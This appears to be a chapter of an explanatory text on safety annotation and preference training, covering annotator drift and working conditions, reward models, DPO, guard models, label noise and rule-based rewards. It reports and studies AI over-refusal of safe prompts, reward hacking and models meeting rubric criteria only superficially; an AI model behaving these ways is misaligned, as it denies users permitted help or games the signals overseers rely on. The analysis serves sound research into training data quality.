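An annotator's standard can also change gradually, which is called drift. After months of questions about locks, she may come to regard lock picking as ordinary. Late in a shift, she may stop reading responses to the end. A run of detailed burglary plans could make her more suspicious, or make the next response look mild by comparison.

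Clear-cut gold items often don't reveal drift, because an annotator will still label them correctly after her standard for borderline cases has changed. Agreement between annotators doesn't reveal it if the whole team drifts together. Hidden repeats, which measure an annotator's consistency with her own earlier labels, are better at revealing drift, especially if the repeated items are borderline cases.

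The direction of label changes can indicate whether an annotator has become stricter or more lenient. Suppose one relabels 60 responses after three months and changes eight labels. If four went from safe to unsafe and four the other way, she is somewhat inconsistent but no stricter than before. If seven became unsafe and one became safe, she has probably become stricter. If each change were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about 7% of the time, so the developer should investigate further before drawing a conclusion.

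When an annotator labels repeated items differently, the developer can look for the cause by varying when those items appear. Changes concentrated at the end of shifts suggest fatigue, and changes that follow a run of severe items suggest that the run affected the annotator. If all the annotators' labels have changed in the same direction, a recent training session or an informal ruling is a more likely explanation. Shorter shifts may help with fatigue, and shuffling the queue may help by breaking up runs of severe items. If the whole group has changed, the developer should hold another calibration session.

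### Conditions that work against consistency

Many of these safeguards depend on annotators having time to read and someone to ask. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* describes American data workers who often have neither. The Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA), part of the Communications Workers of America, and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 workers for their report between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. They found respondents through social media and worker networks, so people with complaints may have been more likely to answer. The form for their *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey* also gives supporting organisations that build "worker power" as one of the survey's aims. The report's percentages therefore describe the respondents, who included search raters and writers as well as safety evaluators, and may not hold for the whole workforce.

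Only 14% of respondents said that the standards for staying in good standing were completely clear. A worker at the contractor GlobalLogic said she had almost no training and a 97% accuracy target based on documents that didn't cover the range of responses she had to rate. If an employer checked that target with 20 gold items, only a perfect score would meet it, and an annotator whose true accuracy was 97% would fail 46% of the time. Of the 31% of respondents who had been suspended, 88% received no pay during the suspension.

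AWU-CWA and TechEquity also state that 87% of respondents are "regularly" assigned tasks they lack adequate training for. That figure appears to count everyone who didn't answer "never", including the 37% who chose "at least once per month". The share who said it happened several times a week or more was 46%, which is still high.

Of the respondents, 26% were not paid for training time and 53% were not paid for qualification tests. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, based on more than 50 interviews across four continents, also reports that training at the platform Outlier is mostly unpaid. An annotator who isn't paid to study version 2 of L1 has a good reason to skim it.

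Time limits could affect labels more directly. More than half of the respondents with target times said the targets were often too short to do the work accurately. A Telus worker said he might have to check a three-hour video for violations and be paid for only five minutes. An annotator in that position could easily stop reading R3 before the bypass paragraph and answer "safe". A former Outlier worker said that on some red-teaming tasks, workers had two hours to make a model misbehave and earned nothing if they failed. This gave them the opposite incentive, to count a borderline response as a violation.

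Some of the material is also distressing. Employers had asked 70% of respondents to sign a consent form for sensitive content, and 11% said they would lose their job if they refused. Another Telus worker had watched videos of people dying and cats being tortured, and feared she would get no tasks if she opted out. Yet 62% said their employer offered no mental health support, and only 1% had a cap on the time they spent on such content. Tahlia Kirk, a technical writer at Accenture, suggested limiting these roles to between six months and a year, then moving people to other work at the same pay. That would protect people and might also reduce drift caused by long exposure.

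The union report contains no replies from the companies. Google had responded to similar complaints in the *Guardian* earlier in September 2025. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) reproduces its statement that suppliers employ the raters and that the ratings help measure how well Google's systems work but "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". GlobalLogic declined to comment. Google didn't say in its statement whether raters have enough time or training, and careless ratings would distort a measurement even if no model were trained on them.

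The survey didn't examine anyone's labels, so it can't show how many errors these conditions cause. The workers' accounts make it plausible that the conditions cause some. A developer could measure the effect of time limits by randomly assigning annotators different limits for the same gold items.

### When annotators use AI

An annotator with five minutes to read a long response may be tempted to ask a chatbot to judge it. If the annotator copies the chatbot's verdict, the developer gets a model's judgement instead of the human one it paid for. If several annotators use the same chatbot, their agreement is also misleading, as it is when they all see the same suggested label.

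Contractors training OpenAI's models have lost work for using AI to do their tasks, Cox (2026) reported for 404 Media in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*. He spoke to three contractors and obtained internal documents, one of which indicated that a project's workforce can exceed 10,000. Two of his interviewees knew of removals for AI use. One contractor said "tons" had been caught, which suggests the problem is common but is not a usable figure. Mercor, which employed two of the contractors, told Cox that its contracts prohibit using language models and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used one. The 404 Media report contained no detailed public reply from OpenAI, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*.

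The documents tell reviewers not to use AI detectors, because they are unreliable, and not to use AI themselves, even Grammarly. Reviewers should judge the overall pattern of someone's work instead of relying on one clue. The signs they look for include repeated words, punctuation typical of AI writing and very fast work.

It is sensible to distrust AI detectors, but a reviewer's impression may not be much more reliable. Experienced annotators also work quickly, and some people like using dashes, so neither shows that an annotator used AI. Reviewers must not tell annotators why they suspect them, since that would make AI use easier to hide, but this leaves an innocent annotator with nothing specific to answer. It would be fairer to give the annotator a new response on a call and ask her to label it and explain how L1 applies. This would also work when she only clicks "safe" or "unsafe" and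 leaves no writing to examine.

Other employers seem to want the opposite. AWU-CWA and TechEquity quote a GlobalLogic worker on Google's models who said raters were told to ask Gemini, Google's chatbot, instead of researching what they didn't know. The Chinese standard allows annotation tools based on generative AI if they comply with the law. Developers should state in the instructions which tools, if any, annotators may use and for which parts of the task.

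Some bad labels are deliberate. A fourth contractor, who had trained models for various AI companies, told Cox that they either chose responses at random or picked the worst one on purpose. Gold items would quickly reveal either habit if the contractor did it all the time. Someone guessing between two responses has about a one in 800 chance of getting at least 17 of 20 right, and someone who always picks the worse response would get almost none right. But a contractor who deliberately got one comparison in ten wrong would miss only about two of the 20, which looks like ordinary error.

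The contractor doubted that a bad choice made much difference, because hundreds of others were rating too. That is reasonable when several people label each item and the developer takes a majority vote, but when each comparison gets only one label, the bad choice goes directly into the training data.

### What a model's opinion does to a person's

Some developers show annotators a model's opinion, as Ji and colleagues did with GPT-4's suggested safety labels and reasons. Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, tested how much a model's arguments can change people's judgements. They took 100 questions from two tests of common sense, one about social situations and one about general knowledge. For each question, GPT-4o wrote one argument for and one against both the correct answer and a randomly chosen wrong answer. One question asked where someone without a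 car might listen to talk radio in private. The correct answer was the bedroom, and the argument against it was that many people share their homes.

People recruited online rated how plausible each answer was, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely), after reading the argument for it, the argument against it or both. Five people rated each answer in each condition, which gave 3,000 ratings. The researchers compared these with 1,000 ratings from an earlier study in which people saw no arguments. The table gives the average change, with the social test first and the general knowledge test second.

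| Argument shown | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| For the answer | −0.26, −0.44 | +0.47, +0.45 |
| Against the answer | −1.39, −1.08 | −0.49, −0.45 |
| Both | −0.75, −0.65 | +0.05, −0.17 |

Arguments against correct answers had the largest effect, lowering ratings by more than a point. Arguments in favour made wrong answers seem more plausible and correct ones less plausible. Palta and colleagues suggest that defending something obvious makes people wonder whether it is in doubt. Showing arguments for and against together didn't restore the original ratings of correct answers.

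These were common-sense questions, and nobody applied a policy. The researchers also chose GPT-4o because its arguments seemed the most convincing in a small trial, and they didn't test the effect of suggesting a label without an argument. So the effect may be a different size for safety labels. But the arguments changed people's opinions on subjects they already understood, without introducing any new facts. An annotator who is unsure about L1 has less reason to reject a confident argument.

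A model's suggestion can also be useful, since one that quotes R3's bypass paragraph may alert an annotator who had missed it. The developer can keep this benefit by having her submit her own label before she sees the suggestion, then letting her revise it. The developer should save both labels. It can also include some wrong suggestions on gold items and count how often she abandons a correct label for one. If that happens often, the final labels are less independent than they look.

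### What the law requires

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China. Under Article 8, a company that uses people to label data during development must write clear, specific and workable rules, assess the quality of the labels, check samples for accuracy and train the annotators. Article 19 requires the company to explain its labelling rules to inspectors on request.

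The 2025 standard gives more detail than the Measures, but the catalogue entry *Cybersecurity technology* (2025) lists it as a recommended standard, so it doesn't have the same force. Besides the exams and reviews, it covers record-keeping. When someone corrects a label, the organiser must record both versions, who made each one and when. The organiser must also record how disputes were settled. The standard suggests that safety items make up at least 3% of a dataset, with at least 200 for each type of risk. The 2024 draft had suggested 30% of the data for fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to its tasks.

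"Safety" here includes suppressing criticism of Communist Party rule as well as preventing physical harm and disinformation, according to CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a Georgetown University research centre's translation of the draft. In the final version, one example of an unsafe response gives steps for building a perpetual motion machine. The response breaks the rules because it gets physics badly wrong.

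Neither Chinese text requires annotators to write a rationale for each label. The record of a correction would show that someone changed R3 from safe to unsafe on a certain date, but it need not mention "entitled". The EU AI Act is less specific about annotation. Its Annex IV requires the technical documentation for high-risk AI systems, such as those used for recruitment and credit scoring, to describe labelling procedures where relevant. A developer could do this without recording the reason for any single label.

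## Training a model on the labels and rationales

Under version 2 of L1, an annotator should rank R2 first among the three responses to the locked-out flatmate because it lists lawful ways in. R1 only refuses, while R3 lists the same lawful ways but adds steps for bypassing the lock. The invented policy ranks an unsafe answer below an unhelpful one, so R1 should come second and R3 last. The developer then has three comparisons to train on, plus safety labels recording that R1 and R2 comply and R3 doesn't.

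### From choices to scores

To train a reward model on comparisons, developers usually use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt. The predicted probability that people prefer A is 0.5 if the scores are equal and 0.9 if A scores 2.20 higher.

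For each comparison, the reward model's error, or loss, is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). If the model gives R1 and R2 the same score, the loss is 0.69. If it scores R2 higher by 2.20, the loss falls to 0.11. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average loss over all the comparisons.

The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change its result. A reward model's score of zero therefore doesn't mark the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable responses. Suppose annotators compared R3 only with a response that gave the same instructions and also explained how to avoid the building's cameras. They would rightly prefer R3 every time, and it would get the higher score even though it breaks L1.

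### From scores to behaviour

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer then uses the scores to train the main model:

1. The main model writes a response to a new prompt.
2. The reward model scores the response.
3. The training program subtracts a penalty if the main model has become much more likely to write that response than it was before this stage of training.
4. The program adjusts the main model so that responses with better results than expected become more likely and those with worse results become less likely.
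5. The process repeats with other prompts.

For a prompt x and a response y, the quantity that training tries to raise is, on average,

r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)],

where π(y|x) is the probability that the current model writes y, π₀(y|x) is the starting model's probability, and β sets the size of the penalty.

The penalty is needed because the reward model is reliable only for responses like those it learned from. If "locksmith" appeared mostly in winning responses, the reward model might score responses containing the word too highly. Without a penalty, the main model could then learn to recommend a locksmith to someone who had forgotten a computer password. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model's score rises but its answers don't improve.

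### Leaving out the reward model

Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced a shorter route, direct preference optimisation (DPO), in 2023. It starts from the fact that, for any reward model, the best balance between score and penalty is a main model with

π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β).

Turning this round gives r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)], plus a term that is the same for every response to the prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between two scores, so that term cancels. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CompassDPO*, write the difference as

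s = β {log[π(chosen|x)/π(rejected|x)] − log[π₀(chosen|x)/π₀(rejected|x)]},

and the loss is −log σ(s), as before. The developer can therefore adjust the main model directly on the annotators' comparisons.

Suppose β is 1, the starting model was equally likely to write R1 and R2, and people prefer R2 90% of the time. To match that preference, the trained model has to become nine times as likely to write R2 as R1.

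DPO is simpler and takes less compute, but it learns only from pairs that someone has already compared. A separate reward model can score new responses to prompts no annotator has seen. In both methods, a mistaken comparison trains the model to favor the worse response.

### Separate scores for helpfulness and harm

A single score has to combine helpfulness and safety, and the developer can't easily change the balance later. Josef Dai and colleagues' Safe RLHF, also from 2023, instead trains a reward model on comparisons of helpfulness and a separate cost model on comparisons of harm. Ji and colleagues collected the two kinds of judgement separately, so their data suits this method.

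The cost model also learns from the safety labels, which push its output above zero for unsafe responses and below zero for safe ones. This supplies the zero that comparisons alone lack. Training then tries to make the average reward as high as possible while keeping the average cost below a limit. It does so by maximising

reward − λ × cost,

and raising λ while the average cost is over the limit, then lowering it once the cost is under.

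The table shows invented scores for the three responses. R3 has the highest reward because it offers the locked-out user one more way in.

| | Reward | Cost | Total if λ = 0.1 | Total if λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | −1 | −1 | −0.9 | 0 |
| R2 | 1.5 | −1 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| R3 | 2 | 1 | 1.9 | 1 |

R3 ranks first when λ is below 0.25, and R2 ranks first when it is above. R1 ranks below R2 at every λ because the two have the same cost.

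That depends on the annotators recording that R1 and R2 are equally safe. If the form required them to choose one as safer, and they usually picked the refusal, the cost model might give R1 a cost of −3. R1 would then score higher than R2 whenever λ was above 1.25, and the model would learn to refuse a request that the policy allows. Because the limit applies to the average cost, a large number of low-cost refusals could also offset a few real violations.

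### Training a guard model

A guard model can be trained on the safety labels without the rationales. It reads the prompt and the response and outputs a probability q that the response is unsafe. The loss is −log q if the annotator's label was "unsafe" and −log(1 − q) if it was "safe". The developer then chooses a threshold for q above which the guard blocks a response.

R2 and R3 are a good pair for this purpose, because they differ only in the bypass paragraph. But if the developer forgot to relabel some responses after amending L1, the guard would be trained on contradictory labels. If 40% of responses like R3 still had a "safe" label from version 1, the guard would tend towards a q of about 0.6 for all of them, and with a threshold of 0.7 it would let them through.

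Ji and colleagues trained a guard model on their labels and tested it on a roughly equal mix of safe and unsafe answers. It was 93% accurate and caught 94% of the unsafe answers, while wrongly flagging 7.65% of the safe ones. Meta's Llama Guard 2 was 88% accurate on the same test and wrongly flagged 10.7% of the safe answers. The comparison favours the new guard because its training labels followed the same guidelines as the test, while Llama Guard 2's followed a different policy.

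A false alarm rate of 7.65% is a bigger problem in ordinary use, where unsafe responses are rare. If 2% of 10,000 responses were unsafe, the guard would catch 188 of the 200 violations but also flag about 750 safe responses. A developer that blocked every flagged response would create about four over-refusals for each violation it prevented.

### Random errors

Suppose people who apply the policy correctly prefer R2 to R1 with a probability of 0.9, but annotators randomly click the wrong response 20% of the time. R2 then wins in 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 of the recorded comparisons. The reward model learns this lower probability, so the gap between the two scores falls from log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 to log(0.74/0.26) = 1.05. The last column of the table assumes that β is 1 and that the starting model was equally likely to write either response.

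| Labels flipped | Learned probability | Score gap | R2 becomes this many times as likely as R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 2.20 | 9.0 |
| 10% | 0.82 | 1.52 | 4.6 |
| 20% | 0.74 | 1.05 | 2.8 |
| 30% | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.9 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 | 1.0 |

Random errors weaken the preference for R2 but don't reverse it while fewer than half the labels are wrong. The reward model will still rank the two correctly if it has enough data, but with limited data it can get close comparisons wrong by chance. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) warns that a large reward model can also memorise individual wrong labels instead of averaging them out.

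If the developer knows the share of flipped labels, ε, it can correct the loss. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives this version for DPO:

L = [(1 − ε) × (loss for the pair as labelled) − ε × (loss for the pair reversed)] / (1 − 2ε)

The reversed losses cancel when averaged over random label flips, leaving the loss that correct labels would have given. The denominator is zero at ε = 0.5, where the labels contain no information.

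Nobody knows ε very well. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* puts it between 5% and 20% for most real annotation, while *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* estimates 39% for Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data. Bai and colleagues report that Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers agreed about 63% of the time. If the researchers were always right, the crowdworkers were wrong about 37% of the time. If both groups made independent mistakes at the same rate, that rate would be only about 25%. Some of their disagreements were probably about values, and "flipped" isn't the right description for those labels.

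### Measured effects on trained models

Liu and colleagues tested the effect of random errors by flipping some of the safety comparisons in a 30,000-pair version of Ji and colleagues' data. They trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, with ordinary DPO. The table shows the share of the model's responses to test prompts that two automatic judges, MD-Judge and Nemotron Safety Guard, classified as unsafe.

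| Training labels | MD-Judge | Nemotron |
|---|---|---|
| No training on the labels | 73.3% | 26.9% |
| No labels flipped | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| 10% flipped | 60.8% | 17.4% |
| 20% flipped | 66.3% | 23.9% |
| 30% flipped | 69.1% | 25.2% |

Flipping 30% of the labels left only about a quarter of the improvement on either measure. The effect of flipping 10% is unclear, because one judge found more unsafe responses and the other found fewer. The judges also disagree widely about how many responses are unsafe, so the changes in each judge's count are more informative than the counts themselves.

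Their own method, CompassDPO, did much better. On MD-Judge, its rate was 13.0% without added flips and 22.1% with 30% flipped. The method partly reverses a few comparisons in each batch that contradict what the model has learned so far, and it limits the influence of comparisons with a very high loss. This helps if those comparisons are mistakes, but the first few hundred labels under version 2 of L1 would also contradict what a model had learned from version 1. The method cannot tell such corrections from errors. Liu and colleagues note that they did not design it to prevent over-refusal.

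Even without added label flips, the corrected loss for random errors worked far better than ordinary DPO on some larger models. For Llama-3-8B, MD-Judge's rate fell from 26.6% to 6.6%. The original labels may already have contained many errors, but the corrected loss also keeps pushing the two responses apart after ordinary DPO would have slowed, so it might have reduced the rate even with perfect labels.

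People make more labeling errors on long or ambiguous items. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) simulated errors whose probability depended on the item. Ordinary DPO's performance dropped quickly as the errors increased. Methods that corrected for an overall error rate did somewhat better, and a method that learned to predict which labels were likely to be wrong did best.

### Errors in one direction

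Suppose a developer has 1,000 comparisons, of which 100 are between a refusal and lawful advice about locks. Annotators label the other 900 correctly, but 60 of the 100 lock labels wrongly favour the refusal because many annotators distrust any answer about getting through a door. Although the overall error rate is only 6%, the reward model learns to score a refusal above lawful advice when a locked-out tenant asks for help.

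Collecting another 10,000 labels from the same people would only make the reward model more certain. The correction for random flips wouldn't help either, because it assumes that 6% of the lock labels are wrong when the true figure is 60%. Nothing in the training data marks the annotators' habit as a mistake, so the model learns it as if it were part of the policy.

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes a case at OpenAI in which annotators ranked responses to users who talked about self-harm. Some annotators favoured responses that gave the phone number of a US suicide hotline, which is no use to someone in another country. Their instinct was sound, and two American annotators could easily have shared it, so a high kappa would not have exposed the problem. Fixing it requires adding a sentence about the user's location to the instructions,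 then finding and relabelling the affected comparisons, which costs money.

The choice of responses to compare can produce a similar bias even if every label is right. When Mu and colleagues first trained a model on their human safety data, it refused every safe prompt in their evaluation. They had asked annotators for a varied set of responses to each prompt, but hadn't said how often the sets for safe prompts should include a bad refusal, and only a third of those sets did. The reward model was therefore trained on about three times as many examples of good refusals as of bad ones. This imbalance caused the refusals even though safety data made up only 1% of the reward model's training data.

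They fixed it by replacing one poor response to each safe prompt with a refusal from a list of about 50. A developer applying L1 should likewise make sure that its lock comparisons often rank a response like R2 above one like R1.

### What Anthropic's data taught

The helpful-and-harmless data from Bai and colleagues at Anthropic is the best-studied example of labels that people collected without a written definition of harm. More than 200 models have used it, by the count of Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*. They read a random 4,200 of the conversations that crowdworkers had chosen as the less harmful of two, and sorted them into three groups:

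- In 11.8%, the model declined for a good reason or explained the problem helpfully.
- In 44.5%, the model was harmless only because it failed, for example by repeating the question or producing nonsense.
- In 43.7%, the response was harmful, but the alternative was worse.

Most of these labels weren't mistakes, because the workers had to choose between two responses and often neither was good. The damage comes from how developers use those choices. Many projects first train a model to imitate the preferred responses, as Chehbouni and colleagues did in their experiments, and then apply DPO. A model that imitates this data learns to produce a lot of nonsense and harmful text. A reward model trained on it learns to score responses that misunderstand the question as safe.

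Chehbouni and colleagues trained three older models that had no earlier safety training on either the helpfulness data alone or the full dataset. They tested the resulting models on XSTest, which contains unsafe prompts and safe ones that sound dangerous.

| Model | Safe prompts refused: helpfulness data | Safe prompts refused: full data | Unsafe prompts refused: helpfulness data | Unsafe prompts refused: full data |
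|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 0.1% | 33.7% | 0.1% | 61.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.1% | 16.0% | 1.4% | 44.2% |
| OPT 2.7B | 0.1% | 26.0% | 1.0% | 62.5% |

The harmlessness data made the models refuse more unsafe prompts, but it also made them refuse between a sixth and a third of the safe ones. The researchers detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", so a response like "I'm so sorry I don't understand" could count as a refusal, which overstates how often the models recognised danger. "Sorry" appeared in 20% of GPT-2's outputs after training on the full data, compared with 0.1% after training on the helpfulness data.

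Refusal rates also differed by the group a prompt mentioned. Words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" were more common in the harmlessness data, while "old" and "young" were more common in the helpfulness data. GPT-2 trained on all the data refused 92% of safe prompts that mentioned African Americans and 20% of those that mentioned older people. Removing every conversation whose prompt contained one of 50 identity terms reduced GPT-2's refusals of safe prompts on XSTest from 33.7% to 23.2%. This is consistent with the model having linked the words themselves with harm. But its refusals of unsafe prompts also fell, and Pythia's refusals of safe prompts rose slightly, so the identity terms can't be the whole cause.

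These models are small and old, and the researchers read each conversation only once, so the percentages won't apply to a current system, though the mechanism probably will. Chehbouni and colleagues also reviewed 100 papers that cite Anthropic's project and found that about half mention a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness. They argue that researchers too readily treat over-refusal as an unavoidable consequence of safety when poor data may be the cause. They are clearly right about R1 and R2, since both are safe and R2 is far more useful. R3 involves a real trade-off, because the paragraph that helps the tenant would help a burglar just as much.

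### Rule-based rewards

Mu and colleagues responded to these problems by taking most of the safety judgements away from annotators and reward models. They split the policy into short statements about a response, which they called propositions, such as "the response contains a short apology" or "the response is judgmental". A language model acting as grader estimates the probability that each proposition is true. The training program then adds the results to the score from a reward model that learned only about helpfulness:

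total reward = reward model's score + Σ wᵢφᵢ

Here φᵢ is usually the grader's probability for proposition i, and wᵢ is the proposition's weight. Suppose the helpfulness scores for R1, R2 and R3 are 0.2, 1.0 and 1.4. The proposition "describes a lawful way in" has a weight of 1 and is true of R2 and R3. "Gives usable instructions for entry" has a weight of −4 and is true only of R3. The totals are 0.2, 2.0 and −1.6, which correctly ranks R2 first, R1 second and R3 last.

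For each prompt, the researchers generated an ideal response, two flawed ones and an unacceptable one. They then fitted most of the weights to make every better response score at least one point more than every worse one. The fitting took a couple of minutes on a laptop. People still had to label 518 responses so that the researchers could refine the grader's instructions. The method also needed an accurate grader, and average accuracy on those responses was 94% for the largest model they tried and 44% for the smallest.

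Researchers on the team then judged responses from three versions of a large model, without knowing which version wrote each one. The combined score in the last column is 2SU/(S + U), where S is the share of responses without disallowed content and U is the share of safe prompts that the model didn't refuse.

| Training | No disallowed content | No over-refusal | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6 | 98.1 | 95.8 |
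| With human safety labels | 100.0 | 84.7 | 91.7 |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3 | 97.0 | 97.1 |

Training with the rules produced a slightly less safe model than training with human labels, but greatly reduced over-refusal. The combined score treats refusing to give a recipe as equally serious as giving weapon instructions, so whether this is the better result depends on the harm. The rule-trained model's combined score was also only 1.3 points higher than that of the model trained only on helpfulness, with standard errors of 0.7 and 0.8. But the helpfulness-only model's score of 95.8 greatly overstates its safety. On 790 prompts from real conversations that an automatic filter had flagged as unsafe, only 69.3% of its responses were free of disallowed content, compared with 96.0% for the model trained with the rules and 99.8% for the one trained with human labels.

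Rules are easier to change than labels. When version 2 of L1 stopped counting a user's claim to live in the flat, a developer using comparisons had to find and redo the affected ones. With rule-based rewards, it could drop the proposition about permission, refit the weights and train again. The method suits conditions that a grader can check one at a time, and is less suited to qualities such as good writing, as OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* acknowledges. The method also moves judgements from people to a model, whose biases can enter the reward.

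In the same article, OpenAI said it had used rule-based rewards since the launch of GPT-4, including for GPT-4o mini, and planned to keep using them. In 2025, with GPT-5, it introduced "safe completions", a training method that rewards the most helpful answer that stays within the policy instead of sorting requests into those to answer and those to refuse. R2 is that kind of answer. Other developers and researchers have let a model apply the whole policy without first splitting it into propositions.

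### What the reasons add

A comparison records that R2 beat R1 but not why. R2 is also longer, friendlier and more detailed, and it contains the word "locksmith". A reward model could learn to favour any of these features. With comparisons alone, ruling out the wrong explanations would take many more examples, including some in which the longer response loses. A rationale could rule them out directly.

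A developer can use a rationale by removing the passage the annotator quoted and training on the result. In their 2007 study of film reviews, Zaidan and colleagues deleted the highlighted phrases from each review and required the classifier to be less confident in its answer for the shortened version. The resulting classifier was more accurate on new reviews than one trained on the labels alone. Deleting the bypass paragraph from R3 happens to leave R2, so the annotator's quotation would give the developer a matching safe example without extra work. This method works less well when a response is unsafe because it omits something, such as a warning.

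Another way is to turn people's reasons into criteria for scoring new responses. OpenAI tried this with material from a survey that its *Collective alignment* (2025) describes. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four responses to each of five to 20 prompts on contentious subjects and explained their choices. They also rated ready-made criteria for a good response and could write their own. Participants had no policy to apply, so this was descriptive annotation. Their rankings agreed about 80% of the time with those of a model instructed to follow OpenAI's Model Spec.

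OpenAI first used the explanations to improve the Model Spec. In one approach, a model looked for patterns in the disagreements and proposed changes. In another, a researcher read the material and proposed changes, and a model checked whether participants' explanations supported them. The researcher noticed that participants wanted the chatbot to pick up indirect signs of suicidal intent, but the automated approach missed this. Nobody asked the participants afterwards whether the proposals reflected what they meant.

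*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) then turned the criteria into scoring guides, or rubrics. It used language models to remove unusable entries, such as "+1" and demands that a response be neutral while taking a side. That left 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria. The full version keeps conflicting views and averages 15.4 criteria per prompt. The core version keeps up to four highly rated, compatible criteria per prompt. A response's core score is the share of those criteria it meets.

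One prompt asked how to adopt a child from Guatemala with forged documents and bribes. The core criteria required the response to give no step-by-step instructions, explain the legal and ethical risks, avoid making bribery seem normal and recommend an expert in Guatemalan adoption law. A bare refusal would meet at most two of the four. A similar rubric for the locked-out flatmate would distinguish R1 from R2, which L1 alone can't do.

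To test the rubrics, Hitzig and colleagues had 982 people, including 297 who had not taken part in the original survey, rank new responses to 140 of the prompts. Each prompt had three responses: the original favourite, a version rewritten to meet more of the criteria and a version rewritten to be generally more helpful and clear. People preferred the response with the higher rubric score in a little over 60% of individual comparisons. The rubrics were better at predicting the average ranking across everyone, with the full rubrics ordering 75% of pairs correctly and the core rubrics 76%.

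Four short criteria therefore predicted the group's preferences about as well as 15 or so. But the scores matched an individual's choice only 60% of the time, partly because people disagree with each other, so they are a weak guide to what any one person wants. Participants had also written the criteria for these same prompts, and a developer would need new criteria, or a model that could write them, for every new prompt. On the original survey's responses, the rubrics put only 61% and 58% of pairs in the right order, although the same people had supplied both the rankings and the criteria. Those figures come from a different set of responses, so they aren't directly comparable with the 75%, but they are a reason not to rely on it too much.

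Hitzig and colleagues did not report training a model on the rubrics. Their results show that written reasons contain information about preferences, but they do not show that a model trained on reasons would behave better than one trained on rankings alone. They also warn that a model rewarded for its rubric score might learn to meet the criteria only superficially. In the lock example, it might add "contact your landlord" to every answer, even when the user is the landlord.

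A developer could test whether rationales are worth their cost in training by spending the same amount on two datasets, one with labels alone and a smaller one with labels and reasons. It could then train a model on each and compare the two models on lock questions that experts had labelled. The test should include answers with misleading surface features, such as a short answer that is safe and useful or a long, polite one that explains how to bypass the lock, because knowing the annotator's reason should help most in those cases.

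## Letting models apply the policy

After amending L1, the developer had to retrain its annotators and find the old labels that needed redoing. With a model labeller, the developer could put version 2 in the model's instructions and relabel every stored response overnight. The developer gives the model the policy and the item, tells it which part to judge and lists the labels it may use. The model returns a label, often with written reasoning. For R3, the output might contain a quotation from the bypass paragraph, a note that nobody has verified where the user lives and the label "unsafe, L1". Researchers often call such a model a judge.

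### From principles to a policy in the prompt

Anthropic's Constitutional AI, introduced in December 2022, was an early example. The researchers wrote a short list of principles, had a model criticise and revise its own answers according to them, and trained the model on the revised answers. A model then compared pairs of new answers and chose the one that better fitted a principle. The researchers trained the reward model on these choices instead of people's comparisons of harmlessness, but people still compared answers for helpfulness.

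OpenAI's deliberative alignment, from December 2024, taught the policy to the main model. A model with access to the relevant rules wrote reasoning and answers, and a second model with the same rules scored them. OpenAI trained on the best examples after removing the rules from the prompts, so the main model had to learn to recall them. The second model's scores also guided later reinforcement learning. Rule-based rewards, from earlier in 2024, used a model to check separate statements about each response.

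With Constitutional AI and deliberative alignment, changing the policy means retraining the main model. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two open models that avoid this because they take the developer's policy as input each time they label something. They are based on an internal tool called Safety Reasoner, which OpenAI trained to apply policies by rewarding it for matching gold labels from human experts.

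Having a model read the policy for every item is slow and takes a lot of computing power. For subjects such as self-harm, OpenAI first uses small classifiers to find relevant content, and Safety Reasoner reviews only that. Even so, safety reasoning has used up to 16% of total computing power in some launches. OpenAI also says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can be more accurate than a model that reads the policy.

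OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) describes a test in which the models applied several policies at once. An item counted as correct only if the model matched the gold labels for all of them. The larger open model got 46.3% of items right and Safety Reasoner got 52.2%. Scores this low are possible even when a model is accurate on each policy. A model that was right 93% of the time on each of ten policies, with independent errors, would match all ten labels on only 48% of items.

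Other systems use several models for each item. In CourtGuard, by Suleymanov and colleagues, a program retrieves the policy passages that most resemble the response. One model argues that the response breaks the policy, another defends the response, and after two rounds a third scores the threat. Retrieval helps with long policies, but if a response contains lock-picking steps, the search might find L1 and miss the clause on danger to life. The best version averaged 87% accuracy over eight tests, compared with 82% for the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model. The debate added little, though, because the model behind that version averaged 85% when it reasoned through each item alone.

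### Does the policy change the label?

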